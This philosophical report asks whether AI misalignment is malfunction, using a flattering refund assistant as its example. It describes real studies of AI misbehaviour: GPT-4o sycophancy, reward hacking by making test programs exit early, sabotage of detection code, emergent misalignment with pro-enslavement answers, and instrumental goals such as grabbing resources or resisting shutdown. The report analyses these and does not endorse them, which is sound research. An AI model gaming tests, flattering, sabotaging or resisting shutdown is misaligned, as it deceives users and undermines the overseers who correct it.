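Neander excludes artifacts from this account because she thinks a designer's choice gives an artifact its function immediately, but others include them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Crawford Elder counts both cats' whiskers and floor lamps as *copied kinds*. Members of a copied kind share a distinctive shape or make-up, a usual place relative to other things, and a function that comes from a mechanism that copies things of that shape because they perform well. Cats pass on whiskers because whiskers help them get around in the dark, and households copy floor lamps from one another for much the same reason.

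Lamps don't copy themselves, so one might object that their functions come entirely from human intentions. Elder answers that the history of lamps shapes what a lamp-maker intends. Beth Preston argues similarly that societies reproduce the intentions along with the objects. People who grow up with plates learn to make plates, and nobody could intend to put a plate under a potted plant in a society without plates. Eaton (2020), in *Artifacts and Their Functions*, rejects both the maker's intentions and current use as the source of an artifact's function, and applies Millikan's account of biological functions instead.

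Dennett's coin device shows how this differs from a theory based on use. When the device arrives in Panama, an etiological theorist should say that its function is still to detect US quarters, because that is why the factory kept making such devices. Detecting quarter-balboas becomes its function only once owners there order more because the devices accept that coin. Similarly, if law firms started using an AI model last week to summarise witness statements, that isn't yet one of its functions.

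### New devices and useless charms

A failed prototype has no ancestors whose success could give it a function. An etiological theorist can accept that it has no function, but then the first AI model of a new type could not malfunction by failing to do what its makers intended.

Millikan avoids this by allowing two kinds of proper function. A thing has a *direct* proper function if people or nature reproduced its ancestors because of some effect they had. It has a *derived* proper function if whatever produced it has the direct function of producing things for some purpose. For instance, a chameleon may turn a shade of brown that no chameleon has been before. The mechanism that changes its colour has the direct function of matching the animal to its surroundings, so the new shade has the derived function of camouflage. In Millikan's view, human intentions likewise have the function of bringing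 about what people intend. If an inventor sets out to make a can opener, the result has the derived function of opening cans, even if it doesn't work.

The refund assistant could get derived functions in two ways. First, the lab intended to build an honest assistant, so honesty is a derived function of what it built, just as opening cans is for the inventor's device. Second, the assistant could get a function from the history of its training method. Butlin points out that forms of learning have functions, and labs plausibly copied the practice of training on human ratings from one another because it produced assistants that people found useful. If so, being useful to people is a derived function of whatever the practice produces. The assistant would have both functions even if its own training had never rewarded honesty or usefulness.

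Fertility charms raise the opposite difficulty. People have made them in great numbers, but no charm ever made anyone fertile, so success cannot explain the copying. Preston calls the functions of such things *phantom functions*. Parsons, in *Phantom Functions and the Evolutionary Theory of Artefact Proper Function*, discusses feng shui mirrors, which are for deflecting qi energy, though no mirror can do so. Preston concluded that such cases refute the etiological theory of artifacts, while Parsons argues that the theory can account for them. Preston also proposed a criterion that lets phantom functions be proper functions, but Holm (2017), in *The Problem of Phantom Functions*, objects that the criterion cannot explain why a charm is *supposed* to do what it can't.

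One could say instead that people copy charms because of something charms really do, such as comfort their wearers. This is close to the "placebo capacity" that Toyoshima and Jansen attribute to amulets. But this account has an awkward consequence for the software sold as a way to identify dishonest job applicants from photographs. If companies keep buying the software because it reassures hiring managers, then reassuring them is its function. Baker's definition implied only that the software doesn't malfunction when it rejects an honest applicant. The etiological theorist would have to add that the software is working properly in that case, as long as the manager feels reassured.

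### Whether a broken thing leaves its type

The philosopher Paul Sheldon Davies argues that etiological theories can't account for malfunction. In the peppered moth, selection favoured wings of a particular colour, not moth wings in general, so the type that has its function because of selection contains only wings of that colour. By the same reasoning, the type of heart that has the function of pumping contains only hearts that can pump. A heart that can't pump is outside the type, so it doesn't have the function and can't fail to perform it. Davies thinks widening the type to include all hearts or all moth wings doesn't help, because the theory would then assign the function to variants that selection never favoured.

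Defenders of the theory can reply that Davies shows, at most, that a thing must start out able to perform its function. He gives no argument that it must stay able. A kettle whose element burns out after two years joined the type when it left the factory, and it can remain a member. But this reply doesn't cover a kettle that left the factory with its element unconnected, or a heart malformed from birth. The refund assistant is more like these, because it has never been able to contradict a mistaken customer.

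To include such cases, a defender can relax the conditions for membership, so that a thing belongs to the type if it descends from members that succeeded and the process that produced it was close enough to the one that produced them. In Holt-Oram syndrome, for example, a mutation in a single gene often leaves a defect in the wall between the two sides of the heart. The process has gone wrong but is still recognisably the one that makes hearts, so the result is a defective heart. If it had produced only a lump of misplaced tissue, the lump would not be a heart and could not malfunction as one.

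The refund assistant seems to fall within the range, because its lab used the ordinary process for making assistants, but with careless raters. The range has no clear boundary. If a training run collapses and leaves a model that prints random characters, it is hard to say whether the lab has made a defective assistant or no assistant at all.

### One network and no offspring

Selection normally means that some members of a population leave more copies than others. An ordinary training run adjusts a single network rather than selecting among many. If functions require reproduction, the run gives nothing in the network a direct function.

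Garson thinks that requiring reproduction is arbitrary. Neurons don't have offspring, but some outlast others because of what they do, and he holds that this is enough to give them new functions. He thinks learning by trial and error can create functions too. If an infant finds that a piercing cry is more likely to bring its father, and starts to cry that way more often, then bringing the father is a function of the cry. On Garson's theory, a trait's function is an activity that caused it to reproduce or persist better than the alternatives in a population.

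Critics object that this gives functions to too many things. Hard rocks on a beach outlast soft ones because they are hard, but their hardness isn't for resisting erosion, and a rock that crumbles isn't malfunctioning. Garson first replied that the rocks aren't a population, since one rock's erosion doesn't affect another's. The critics then imagined rocks in a tumbler, where they grind each other down. Garson now says that members of a population must affect one another by using common resources, so that one member's use helps or hinders the others' use. Two mice running for the same food pellet meet this condition, but rocks in a tumbler don't.

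A model's habits arguably meet it too. The probabilities of its possible replies to a message add up to one, so making an agreeable reply more likely makes the others less likely. The habit of agreeing with customers therefore competes with the habit of correcting them, rather as the mice compete. The comparison is imperfect because habits share weights and can't be counted as mice can. But an infant's ways of crying can't be counted that way either, and Garson accepts those.

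Butlin reaches a similar conclusion without relying on populations. He follows the philosopher Nicholas Shea. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) lists the three processes that Shea thinks can fix functions: natural selection, contributing to the persistence of a single organism or system, and learning from feedback. Butlin says that in both selection and learning, something acts on its environment, the environment responds, and the response determines which of the thing's features last. The function of a feature that lasts is the effect that made it last. In a neural network, such features include dispositions to behave in certain ways and combinations of weights. Goldstein and Levinstein also treat training as artificial selection in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024), as part of an argument about what a network's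 internal states represent. They say that the function of a configuration of weights depends on its role in reducing error during training.

### A toy model of flattery

Suppose that when training begins, the refund assistant corrects mistaken customers half the time (the accurate habit) and agrees with them the other half (the agreeable habit). Raters give accurate replies an average score of 0.6 and agreeable ones 0.7. Each round of training multiplies the odds of agreeing by the ratio of the two scores, so after *n* rounds the odds are (0.7 ÷ 0.6)ⁿ to 1.

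| Rounds of training | Odds of agreeing | Agreeable replies | Accurate replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 1.17 to 1 | 54% | 46% |
| 10 | 4.7 to 1 | 82% | 18% |
| 20 | 21.8 to 1 | 96% | 4% |

The numbers are invented, and real training adjusts weights by a more complicated rule. But biologists use the same arithmetic for two types of organism that reproduce at different rates. The example shows how a slight preference among raters can almost eliminate accurate replies, even if no rater wants that.

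The assistant's habit of agreeing became dominant because raters liked the replies it produced, so by Butlin's rule the habit's function is to please raters. The assistant was therefore functioning properly when it agreed with the customer that she was too late for a refund.

Approval may be too general to be the function. Every trait that selection favours in zebras helps them leave offspring, but biologists say that stripes are for deterring flies, which is the particular way stripes help. Similarly, the habit may be for agreeing with people, and raters' approval may be only the reason training kept it. The verdict is the same in that case, because the assistant did agree.

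*The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) supports a different verdict. It distinguishes a language model's immediate task, predicting the next token, from the broader tasks it performs by doing so. Labs that train on human ratings usually tell the raters to reward honesty or truthfulness. Whether a reply matches the facts then affects which behaviors training preserves, so the model acquires the function of making true statements and fails to perform it when it says something false. The model needn't be accurate to have this function, just as a prey animal's alarm response has the function of detecting predators even though it often occurs when none are there. *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024) notes that pre-training alone is less likely to supply such a function because its task is usually just to predict missing words.

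This argument requires the scores to depend on the facts. An instruction to reward honesty is part of the history of selection only if raters follow it. Suppose raters in the toy model check some replies against the facts, giving the accurate ones 0.9 and the agreeable ones 0.1. The two habits score equally on average if raters check one reply in nine. If they check one in five, the average scores become 0.66 and 0.58, and after 20 rounds the assistant agrees with mistaken customers only about 7% of the time. Coelho Mollo and Millière's verdict fits that assistant well. It doesn't fit the one in the refund case, whose raters rarely checked facts. A small difference in how often raters check facts can therefore change what a model is for, without anyone at the lab noticing.

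Two models that behave identically can also have different functions. Butlin imagines training a second system to imitate one that learned by reinforcement. He denies that the imitator is an agent, because its own learning did not depend on how one action leads to later rewards. By similar reasoning, if a lab trained a smaller model to copy the refund assistant's replies, that training would give the smaller model the function of matching the assistant rather than pleasing raters. Similarly, training gave Cappelen and Dever's SmartCredit the function of matching the old human assessors, even where those assessors were prejudiced.

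### Flattery and cheating in real training

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model noticeably *sycophantic*, or too eager to please. The updated model validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes this partly to a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes its changes together weakened the main signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The update did well in automated tests, and a small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test specifically for sycophancy and released the update anyway. Three days later, it began to withdraw the update.

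This diagnosis is OpenAI's own, and the company didn't say how much each signal contributed. If it is right, the model's flattery had much the same history as the agreeable habit in the toy model. OpenAI treated the flattery as a failure, and it did fall short of what the company wanted, but the model was working by the standard of what training had favoured.

Reward hacking, or scoring well on a training signal by means the designers did not want, raises the same issue. MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) studied it at Anthropic in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They gave a pre-trained model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it by reinforcement learning on real coding tasks where such cheating was possible. One trick was to make a program quit early with a signal that the testing software would count as success. The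 model learned to cheat and also began to misbehave in ways the training had not rewarded. When the researchers asked it to help write code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time.

If training history determines function, the cheating was proper functioning, because it earned the scores. Training had never rewarded the sabotage, so it was a side effect, like the noise a heart makes. It was not a malfunction either, unless it stopped the model from doing something that training had favoured. Yet sabotaging safety work is a clear case of misalignment, so on this version of the theory a system can be misaligned without failing to perform any proper function.

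In another version of the experiment, the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable. It still cheated nearly all the time, but its other misbehaviour was 75–90% lower. The scores rewarded cheating in both versions, so cheating had the same etiological function in both. No one could have used that function to predict which model was more likely to sabotage their code.

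### When training doesn't settle the function

Sometimes the history of training doesn't show which effect it favoured. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch, Sharkey and colleagues, 2022) describes the experiment in which an agent playing the game CoinRun ignored a coin and ran to the coin's old location. *Goal misgeneralisation* means that a system stays skilful in a new situation but pursues a goal its designers did not want. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, so the agent could collect it by running right.

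The agent performed its function when it ran past the coin if its habit of running right was for reaching the end of the level, but it malfunctioned if the habit was for getting the coin. One way to decide is to ask which effect caused training to keep the habit. The game rewarded touching the coin but not reaching a bare wall, which suggests that the habit was for getting the coin. But touching the coin also completed the level and triggered the reward. Because these always happened together in training, we cannot tell from the training record whether the habit was for getting coins, completing levels or earning rewards.

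When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in even a few per cent of training levels, the agent missed it much less often. This also made the agent's training history more definite, because running to the end of a level sometimes earned no reward. A lab that wants its model to have a definite etiological function therefore has a reason to vary the training situations.

The refund assistant's history is indefinite in a similar way. During training, the raters were the people the assistant was talking to, or were judging on their behalf, so pleasing raters and pleasing users went together. The shop has no raters. If the function of the agreeable habit is to please whoever is in the conversation, the habit succeeded when the customer thanked the assistant and closed the chat. Its success is less clear if she was furious a week later, when a neighbour told her about the ninety days.

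### Three histories of one assistant

The training run is only one of the histories that could give the refund assistant its function. Another is the commercial history of its model family. Labs keep selling a model, and base later versions on it, if businesses keep paying for it. If retailers renew their licences because the model settles complaints cheaply, then the model family's function is to settle complaints cheaply. The two histories can favour different behaviour. For example, training favoured flattery in the GPT-4o update, but OpenAI withdrew the update within days because of the flattery.

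The assistant also belongs to a kind, the customer-service assistant, that is older than computers. Presumably retailers kept help desks staffed by people, and later used software for the same job, because customers got reliable answers and went on shopping. On Elder's or Preston's account, this history gives the assistant the function of telling customers the shop's terms accurately.

Garson accepts that a trait's functions can conflict. For example, the brain's reward system may have evolved to pursue food and sex, and then acquired the function of pursuing cocaine through learning. Harriet Fagerberg objects to Garson's theory because it allows such conflicts. Garson replies that they are an interesting consequence of the theory, and that narrower theories also allow them, since selection among individuals may favour a trait that selection among groups opposes.

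Biologists can accept such conflicts, but they are a problem for the thesis that misalignment is malfunction. The thesis requires the same source of function for every system, and "the history of selection" could mean the history of the training run, the market or the kind of artifact. The philosophers Mona Simion and Christoph Kelp rank norms that come from an artifact's history above those that come from its design, but applying this ranking would still require choosing which history counts.

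### The verdict from history

The refund assistant did not malfunction by the standard of its training run, because training had favoured agreeing. It was still misaligned with the lab, which wanted honesty. So if function comes from the training run, the thesis is false.

If retailers pay for the assistant because it settles complaints cheaply, then it also performed the function it has through market selection. But it malfunctioned as a customer-service assistant, because it gave a customer the wrong terms. Millikan's account of derived functions also supports calling this a malfunction, because the lab's intention gave the assistant the function of being honest.

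The history of the kind best matches how people judge kettles. Suppose a factory inspector passes shiny kettles and scraps the rest, without ever filling one. Every kettle in the shops is there partly because it was shiny, but a shiny kettle that won't boil water is still broken. The inspector's habits explain why the shop has such a kettle, just as the raters' habits explain why the assistant misled the customer. It is harder to say what a general-purpose model is for, because such models are new and people keep them for many different reasons. The refund assistant has a definite function of this sort only because the retailer gave it a job that people used to do.

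## Where the fault would lie in a trained network

When a kettle won't boil, someone can usually find the fault, such as a burnt-out element or a loose wire, and check the part against another kettle of the same model. The refund assistant is harder to inspect. Every copy has the same weights, so there is no sound copy to compare with the one that misled the customer, and no engineer specified what each weight should be. If the assistant is malfunctioning, it is unclear which part is at fault and what that part should be compared with.

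### The argument that software cannot malfunction

Floridi, Fresco and Primiero (2014), in *On malfunctioning software*, argue that a copy of a program cannot malfunction at all. They divide malfunctions into two kinds. An artifact *dysfunctions* when it does its job worse than it should, like a starter motor with a few missing teeth that sometimes fails to start the car. It *misfunctions* when it does its job but also has an avoidable harmful side effect, like a film camera that takes good pictures but gets hot enough to burn the photographer.

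Their definition of dysfunction, slightly reworded, compares one *token*, or individual item, with others of its *type*:

> A token dysfunctions if and only if it performs its function less reliably or less effectively than one justifiably expects of tokens of its type.

A cheap dart gun that often misses is not dysfunctional if other guns of that model miss as often. If a company designs a ballpoint pen that barely writes on most kinds of paper, the design is bad, but each pen works as well as one can expect of that design, so none is dysfunctional.

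Misfunction depends on whether the side effect is avoidable. An oven that scorches the kitchen floor is misfunctioning, because other ovens cook just as well without scorching it. People don't usually call a petrol car's pollution a malfunction, because burning petrol causes pollution. Floridi and colleagues expect this attitude to change as clean cars become widely available at a similar cost. They also consider the objection that a camera's function is to take pictures *without burning anyone*, which would make the hot camera dysfunctional. They reply that the list of harms to avoid would be endless, so it is better to treat "without burning anyone" as a constraint on how the camera does its job.

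Their argument about software then runs roughly as follows:

1. A token dysfunctions only if it does worse than one expects of its type.
2. All copies of a program contain the same instructions, so on sound hardware no copy does worse than another.
3. If a copy does worse because of the hardware, then the hardware has failed, not the software.
4. Therefore, no copy of a program can dysfunction.
5. A copy misfunctions only if normal copies lack its side effect, but all copies share one design. Therefore, no copy can misfunction.
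6. A program can misfunction as a type if a comparable program does the same job without the side effect, but the cause is then always an error in design or specification.

In 2008, an update to the online game *EVE Online* used a file with the same name as one that Windows needs to start, and several thousand computers would not start. Every copy of the update had the same flaw, so no copy was worse than a normal one. Floridi and colleagues conclude that the mistake lay in the design. Fresco and Primiero had already argued in *Miscomputation* (2013) that "malfunction", as philosophers of artifacts use the word, covers only one of the ways computing can go wrong.

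By this argument, the refund assistant did not malfunction, because every copy would have agreed with the customer. This seems to conflict with Baker, who counts defective design as a source of malfunction, but the disagreement is partly about how to use the word "malfunction". Baker and a defender of the argument can agree that the assistant fails to do what the lab wanted and that the cause is how the lab made it.

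A more important disagreement is about what standard to judge a copy by. Floridi and colleagues imagine a programmer who means to write a program that multiplies two numbers but accidentally writes one that adds them. They say that we should judge copies of this program as adding programs, and that by this standard the copies work. If we judged the refund assistant the same way, by what its weights compute, its function would be whatever it reliably does, and no model could malfunction. One can call adding part of the program's design because the programmer wrote the instruction to add, but nobody wrote the assistant's weights.

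Floridi and colleagues also allow a wider comparison. If no camera of a certain model could take pictures, they say, one might call that model dysfunctional compared with cameras in general. One can compare the refund assistant with other customer-service assistants in the same way. If most of them can read a returns policy and give the correct deadline to a customer who has it wrong, this one is less reliable than one would expect. The comparison is less useful for a new kind of AI model, because there may be no similar working model to compare it with.

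### How copies of a model can differ

Copies of a model can differ more than the argument supposes. Suppose a company that runs the refund assistant for several shops compresses its weights to save memory but does it badly, so the compressed copy confuses dates that the lab's copy gets right. The shops could discover this by comparing the two copies, just as one compares kettles. Floridi and colleagues could reply that the compressed version is a different program, or that the compression software is at fault. They similarly blame the compiler, the program that translates code into machine instructions, when it mistranslates correct code.

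However, a model's output can vary randomly, so two copies may answer the same question differently, just as one copy may if asked twice. If both copies are equally likely to mislead a customer, neither is defective compared with the other, even if only one has misled anybody so far.

De Haas and Houkes (2025), in *Can't Software Malfunction?*, argue that the case against software malfunction rests on two false assumptions. The first, *self-containedness*, is that software is a closed unit that settles what the machine will do. The second, *complete control*, is that engineers fully determine the machine's behaviour through the software. They object that software is now too complex for any technique to find every fault reliably, and that many people and programs take part in making and running it. Software may therefore perform badly even though no hardware has failed and nobody has made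 a design error. In a short note of the same title about the work, de Haas (2025) adds that there is generally no single clear answer to what failed, why, or who could have foreseen it.

Buda, Manganini and Primiero (2025), in *A Philosophical Framework for Data-Driven Miscomputations*, accept much of this criticism but think it leaves engineers with more responsibility than it seems to. They say that in the *EVE Online* case, de Haas and Houkes end up blaming Windows engineers for letting another program delete an essential file, which would still be a design error, though one made at a different company.

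The assumption that a system is self-contained fits a chat assistant poorly. The answers a customer reads depend on the model's weights, the retailer's instructions, the returns policy the retailer supplied and any filter that checks the answers. Two retailers may therefore get very different results from identical copies of the model.

Complete control is an even poorer assumption when the weights come from training. *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* (2024) points out that the method for training a network is well understood, and that students in a first course often have to program the main algorithm. But nobody can survey all the factors that govern what the trained network does. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (2026) argues that the learning process is opaque too. Both can be right, because someone may know the rule for adjusting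 the weights without understanding why millions of adjustments produced the final weights.

However, the lack of complete control undermines only part of the argument against software malfunction. It makes "design error" an odd name for a tendency that nobody designed or knew about. But it doesn't affect the claim that no copy is worse than another, because copies of a file are identical whether or not anyone understands the file. Showing that the refund assistant is defective still requires comparing it with something other than its copies.

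### Checking a network without a blueprint

Floridi and colleagues give the example of a short program for calculating factorials, such as 4 × 3 × 2 × 1. If the input is 0, the program returns 1. Otherwise, it multiplies the input by the factorial of the input minus 1. Anyone who knows what a factorial is can check that these instructions are right, or spot the mistake if a programmer has typed a plus sign instead of a multiplication sign.

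Nobody can check the refund assistant's weights like this. Buda and colleagues argue that a trained model has no ordinary functional specification, meaning a prior statement of what the program should compute. The examples and the training process determine what it computes. A published demand for honesty can't replace a specification, because it doesn't determine every reply. In practice, people can't prove a model correct line by line and have to test it on many cases, as they test a drug.

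Buda and colleagues therefore suggest judging the model together with the data and the process that produced it. They distinguish three kinds of error:

- An *error of design* lies in the training data or the training process, for example when developers choose settings that conflict with one another.
- An *error of prediction* is a mismatch between the model's output and the truth.
- An *error of justification* occurs when a model gives an answer for a bad reason, even if the answer is right.

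Some errors of prediction are inevitable, as the formula *Y* = *F*(*X*) + *ε* shows. Here *X* is the information available to the model, *Y* is the truth, *F* is the real pattern connecting them, and *ε* stands for influences that nobody has measured. Training produces only an approximation of *F*, and even a model that had learned *F* exactly would sometimes be wrong because of *ε*. If every error of prediction were a malfunction, every such model would be malfunctioning, including the best possible one.

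Their example of an error of justification is a program for telling wolves from dogs. The wolves in its training pictures often stood in snow, so the program learned to look at the background. It did well as long as wolves kept appearing in snow.

The refund assistant shows all three kinds of error. The design error is that the ratings favoured agreement when the lab wanted honesty. The false answer about the kettle is, loosely, an error of prediction. The error of justification occurs with another customer, who bought a toaster a hundred days ago and says she is probably too late for a refund. The assistant correctly agrees, since the limit is ninety days, but it does so because she said so. Someone who only checked its answers against the policy would count this conversation as a success, even though the same tendency to agree misled the woman with the kettle.

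For systems whose outputs vary, Buda and colleagues describe a method that measures how far the spread of outputs is from a reference and reports an error if the distance is too great. Someone has to choose that reference, which could be the training data, the world, or what the designer would ideally like. The refund assistant's answers are close to what its raters preferred but far from the shop's policy, so whether the method reports an error would depend on the reference chosen.

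Ferrario instead judges a system by its "contracts", the commitments it has to meet in order to work properly, such as "maintain accuracy above 90%". The reason is that AI systems usually have no standard arrangement of parts, whereas engineers largely agree on how to arrange the parts of an electric kettle. Because the assistant is compared with its contract, it doesn't matter that all its copies are identical. A system can also start to break its contract without changing. If an assistant learned in training that a shop's refund period is ninety days, and the shop then cuts it to sixty, the assistant's answers get worse although its weights are the same. The fault is in the assistant if somebody undertook to keep it up to date. Otherwise, it is hard to say that the assistant has a fault and not just that its circumstances have changed.

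### Manufacturing defects and design defects

American product liability law separates defects in a similar way. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998), an influential statement of that law, says a product has a *manufacturing defect* if it departs from its intended design, even if the maker took all possible care. It has a *design defect* if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced its foreseeable risks and the product is not reasonably safe without that alternative.

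One can find a manufacturing defect by comparing a kettle with its drawings or with other kettles from the same factory. Finding a design defect requires deciding what a reasonable designer would have done, which means weighing safety against things like cost. Floridi and colleagues note that the remedies also differ. A maker can repair one faulty camera, but if every camera of that model overheats, the maker has to recall them all.

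Product liability law mostly covers injuries and damaged property, so the woman with the kettle probably couldn't use it to get her refund. But the distinction still helps to classify what went wrong. Since every copy of the assistant has the same tendency, it looks like a design defect. Judging by the toy model of its training, there was also an alternative design, in which raters would check more replies against the facts. Whether the lab should have paid for that checking is a judgement about what is reasonable, which can't be determined by examining the weights.

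It is hard to avoid that judgement by saying that the assistant has a manufacturing defect because it departs from the lab's specification, which called for honesty. The specification describes how the assistant should behave, whereas the drawings for a kettle describe how to build it. Suppose a company wants its kettle to boil in three minutes but designs an element that is too weak. Every kettle matches the drawings and takes nine minutes. If missing the target were enough for a manufacturing defect, all these kettles would have one, and hardly any defects would count as design defects.

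A better argument for a manufacturing defect starts from the training run. If a drug factory fills ten thousand bottles from a contaminated vat, each bottle has a manufacturing defect even though they are all identical. A training run is like the vat, because every copy of the model comes from it. Runs also depend partly on chance, such as the random weights a network starts with, so the same recipe can produce different models. Suppose a lab trains twenty assistants by one recipe, and all but one of them correct customers who are mistaken. The exception, which agrees with the customers instead, departs from what the recipe normally produces, and all its copies share the fault. Floridi and colleagues allow for this comparison, since they hold that a type can itself be a token of a higher type.

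The refund assistant's defect is probably one of design. Its raters liked agreement and would have pushed any other training run in the same direction, so the fix is to change the training recipe rather than repeat it. With a large model, it may be hard to tell a design defect from a fault in a single run, because few labs will pay for nineteen more runs to compare.

### Whether parts of a network have functions

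So far, this report has attributed the fault to the whole model. When a kettle malfunctions, we can usually be more specific and say that its heating element has failed, because the element has a function of its own, which is to heat the water, and a designer put it there for that purpose. Nobody gave any part of a trained network a particular function in this way.

In *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics*, Hurshman (2024) concludes that the components of opaque networks have no functions derived from intentions, because engineers lack the necessary beliefs about how those components work. If that is right and intentions are the source of function, no component of such a network can malfunction, although the whole system can.

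The paper replies with the example of Roman concrete, which lasts unusually well in seawater because certain minerals in it form plate-like structures that resist fractures. The Romans didn't know this, but they wanted concrete that would survive in the sea. The paper argues that forming these structures is therefore the minerals' function. More generally, a component has the function of doing something if doing it contributes to what people design, deploy or use the whole system to do, even if they have no intentions about the component itself.

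The reply seems right about concrete, but it is harder to apply when a part goes wrong. Taken strictly, the definition has the same problem as Cummins's, since a part that stopped contributing would lose its function. On the paper's account, a component malfunctions if it fails to make its "characteristic contribution", which avoids the problem if we can identify that contribution. We might do so by looking at what the part does in most conversations, or at what it did before the trouble started.

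A part can also work normally and still help to produce a bad answer. Suppose researchers found a part of the refund assistant that registers what the customer believes. This is useful when a customer thinks she has ordered the wrong size of kettle and needs to know how to exchange it. When a customer wrongly thinks she has missed the deadline, the part registers that belief just as accurately, and the assistant then repeats her mistake. If any component is defective, it is the one that should have put the policy ahead of the customer's belief, and the network may contain no such component.

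The oven that scorches the floor is a similar case. Floridi and colleagues explain that it had no adequate heat shield underneath. The makers had never fitted one, so no shield had failed. One can call the oven defective without finding a defective part in it.

### Emergent misalignment

Experiments on *emergent misalignment* provide a real case for testing these views. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues further trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of an assistant answering coding requests with insecure code, without telling the user about the flaws. The examples contained nothing about how to treat people in general. Yet the retrained model sometimes said that AI should enslave humans, or gave dangerous advice, in conversations unrelated to code. On eight questions the researchers selected, it gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, whereas the original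 model gave none.

The researchers also trained a model on the same flawed code but changed the requests so that the user asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as a computer security class. That model did not become broadly misaligned, so the flawed code alone was not enough to cause the change. The misalignment seems to have depended on the assistant covertly giving insecure code to people who hadn't asked for it.

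Wang and colleagues at OpenAI looked for the cause inside such models in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They used a tool that breaks a network's activity into many recurring patterns, called *features*, and compared the features before and after the extra training. A feature they called "toxic persona" had become more active. In ordinary text, it responds most strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made a normal model give misaligned answers, and weakening it in a misaligned model reduced the misalignment. Further training on a few hundred harmless examples was enough to realign a misaligned model.

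On Hurshman's view, the toxic persona feature has no function that comes from anyone's intentions, so it cannot malfunction. We can still say that it causes the bad answers, and engineers can still suppress it, but only the model fails to do what it is for.

On the deployment-function account, if the feature helps a model write convincing villains, then that is one of its functions, because people use language models to write stories. In the misaligned model, the feature seems to do much the same thing, but in response to someone who has asked for advice. The experiments support this, because strengthening the feature in a normal model has a similar effect. The feature works as before but is active at the wrong time, like a car horn that sounds whenever the driver turns left, so the fault is in whatever activates it.

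The feature's activation presumably depends on a great many weights. Before the extra training, these weights kept the activation fairly low when a user asked for advice, and afterwards they did not. If keeping it low was their characteristic contribution, these weights are the part that malfunctions. This verdict relies on comparing the model with its earlier version, as one would compare a faulty kettle with a sound one. We can't make a similar comparison for the refund assistant if it has never been able to contradict a mistaken customer.

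The researchers made their model misaligned on purpose, so for them the experiment worked. But a software company could do the same thing by accident. Suppose it trains a coding assistant on a lot of careless code and finds that the assistant now gives users sinister advice about their marriages. This is a misfunction of the type by Floridi and colleagues' definitions. The assistant has a harmful side effect that is a reason not to use it, and the model trained on the same code with different requests shows that the effect is avoidable. The insecure code is a separate failure, because the company made the assistant to write sound code.

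### Instrumental goals

Safety researchers also worry about behaviour that may not come from a defect in any part, such as the pursuit of *instrumental goals*. These are goals a system pursues because they help it achieve another goal. Standard examples are acquiring resources and avoiding being switched off, which would help with almost any goal. Fourie (2025), in *An Aristotelian Ontology of Instrumental Goals*, argues that such goals are normal consequences of how AI systems are made, rather than failures to be eliminated.

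Fourie starts from Aristotle's distinction between natural things and artifacts. An oak tree grows and reproduces because of what it is, but a bed has no tendency of its own to be slept on. People impose that end on the wood, which makes other things necessary. The bed has to be stable and roughly level, just as a house has to have suitable materials in a suitable arrangement. Aristotle called this *hypothetical necessity* because these things are necessary only if there is to be a bed or a house.

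Fourie argues that if developers train an AI system to plan far ahead and then put it somewhere with limited resources, acquiring resources can become necessary for the end they gave it, even if nobody told it to acquire any. Fourie says this "is not a malfunction". Other instrumental goals may arise by accident, when separate causes coincide. Aristotle's example of such an accident is a man who goes to the market for another reason and happens to meet someone who owes him money. Fourie thinks nobody can foresee all such coincidences in a complex system, so people should manage instrumental goals rather than expect to remove them like software bugs.

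The argument shows at most that *some* means are necessary to an end, and the behaviour that worries people often goes beyond what is necessary. An AI agent that has to analyse a large dataset needs computing power, and it can ask for more. If it breaks into another company's machines instead, it does something the task didn't require. The people who set the task usually also wanted the agent to respect certain limits, so the break-in is a failure by the standard of what they wanted, even if it helped to finish the analysis.

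Whether the tendency can be avoided also matters. If no system could do long-term work without seeking some resources, then seeking them would be like the pollution from a petrol car, and Floridi and colleagues would not call it a misfunction. But Fourie suggests making systems plan over shorter periods, so that they have less need to acquire resources or preserve themselves. If a system that plans less far ahead can do the same job, the tendency is avoidable and looks more like the scorched floor.

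An accidental origin does not rule out a malfunction either. The makers of the navigation app had not foreseen the combination of events that left drivers stranded in the snow, but the app still failed to get people past the congestion. Fourie accepts that an artifact can operate exactly as its structure determines and still malfunction relative to what people intended. An agent that resists being switched off may therefore be malfunctioning if its designers meant it to stop when told, even if it has no broken part and its training made the resistance likely.

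## Whether malfunction is a descriptive or an evaluative notion

Suppose a dictatorship's secret police buy a machine for giving prisoners electric shocks, and its switch jams. The machine is malfunctioning, even though the prisoner and any decent person who hears about it are glad. An engineer who thinks no one should have built it could still find the fault, and she and the interrogator would agree about what it was.

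Cases like this suggest that malfunction is a purely descriptive notion. The argument can be put in premises:

1. What designers intended an artifact to do, what people use it for and which effects history selected it for are matters of fact.
2. Whether the artifact does that thing, in the conditions those people or that history involved, is a matter of fact.
3. An artifact malfunctions if and only if it fails to do that thing in those conditions.
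4. Therefore, whether an artifact malfunctions is a matter of fact.

Premise 3 replaces the words "supposed to" with a fact about people or history, and some philosophers think this leaves something out. Premise 2 depends on what the function is and how precisely someone has specified the conditions, although it looks uncontroversial.

### Standards that prescribe nothing

Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander both accept that functions are normative in a thin sense. A functional norm is a standard that a thing can fall short of, but it doesn't imply that anyone should do anything. For example, the hooks on a pork tapeworm's head were selected for holding on to the wall of the gut. Blunt hooks fall short of that standard, but it doesn't follow that the host should help the worm hold on.

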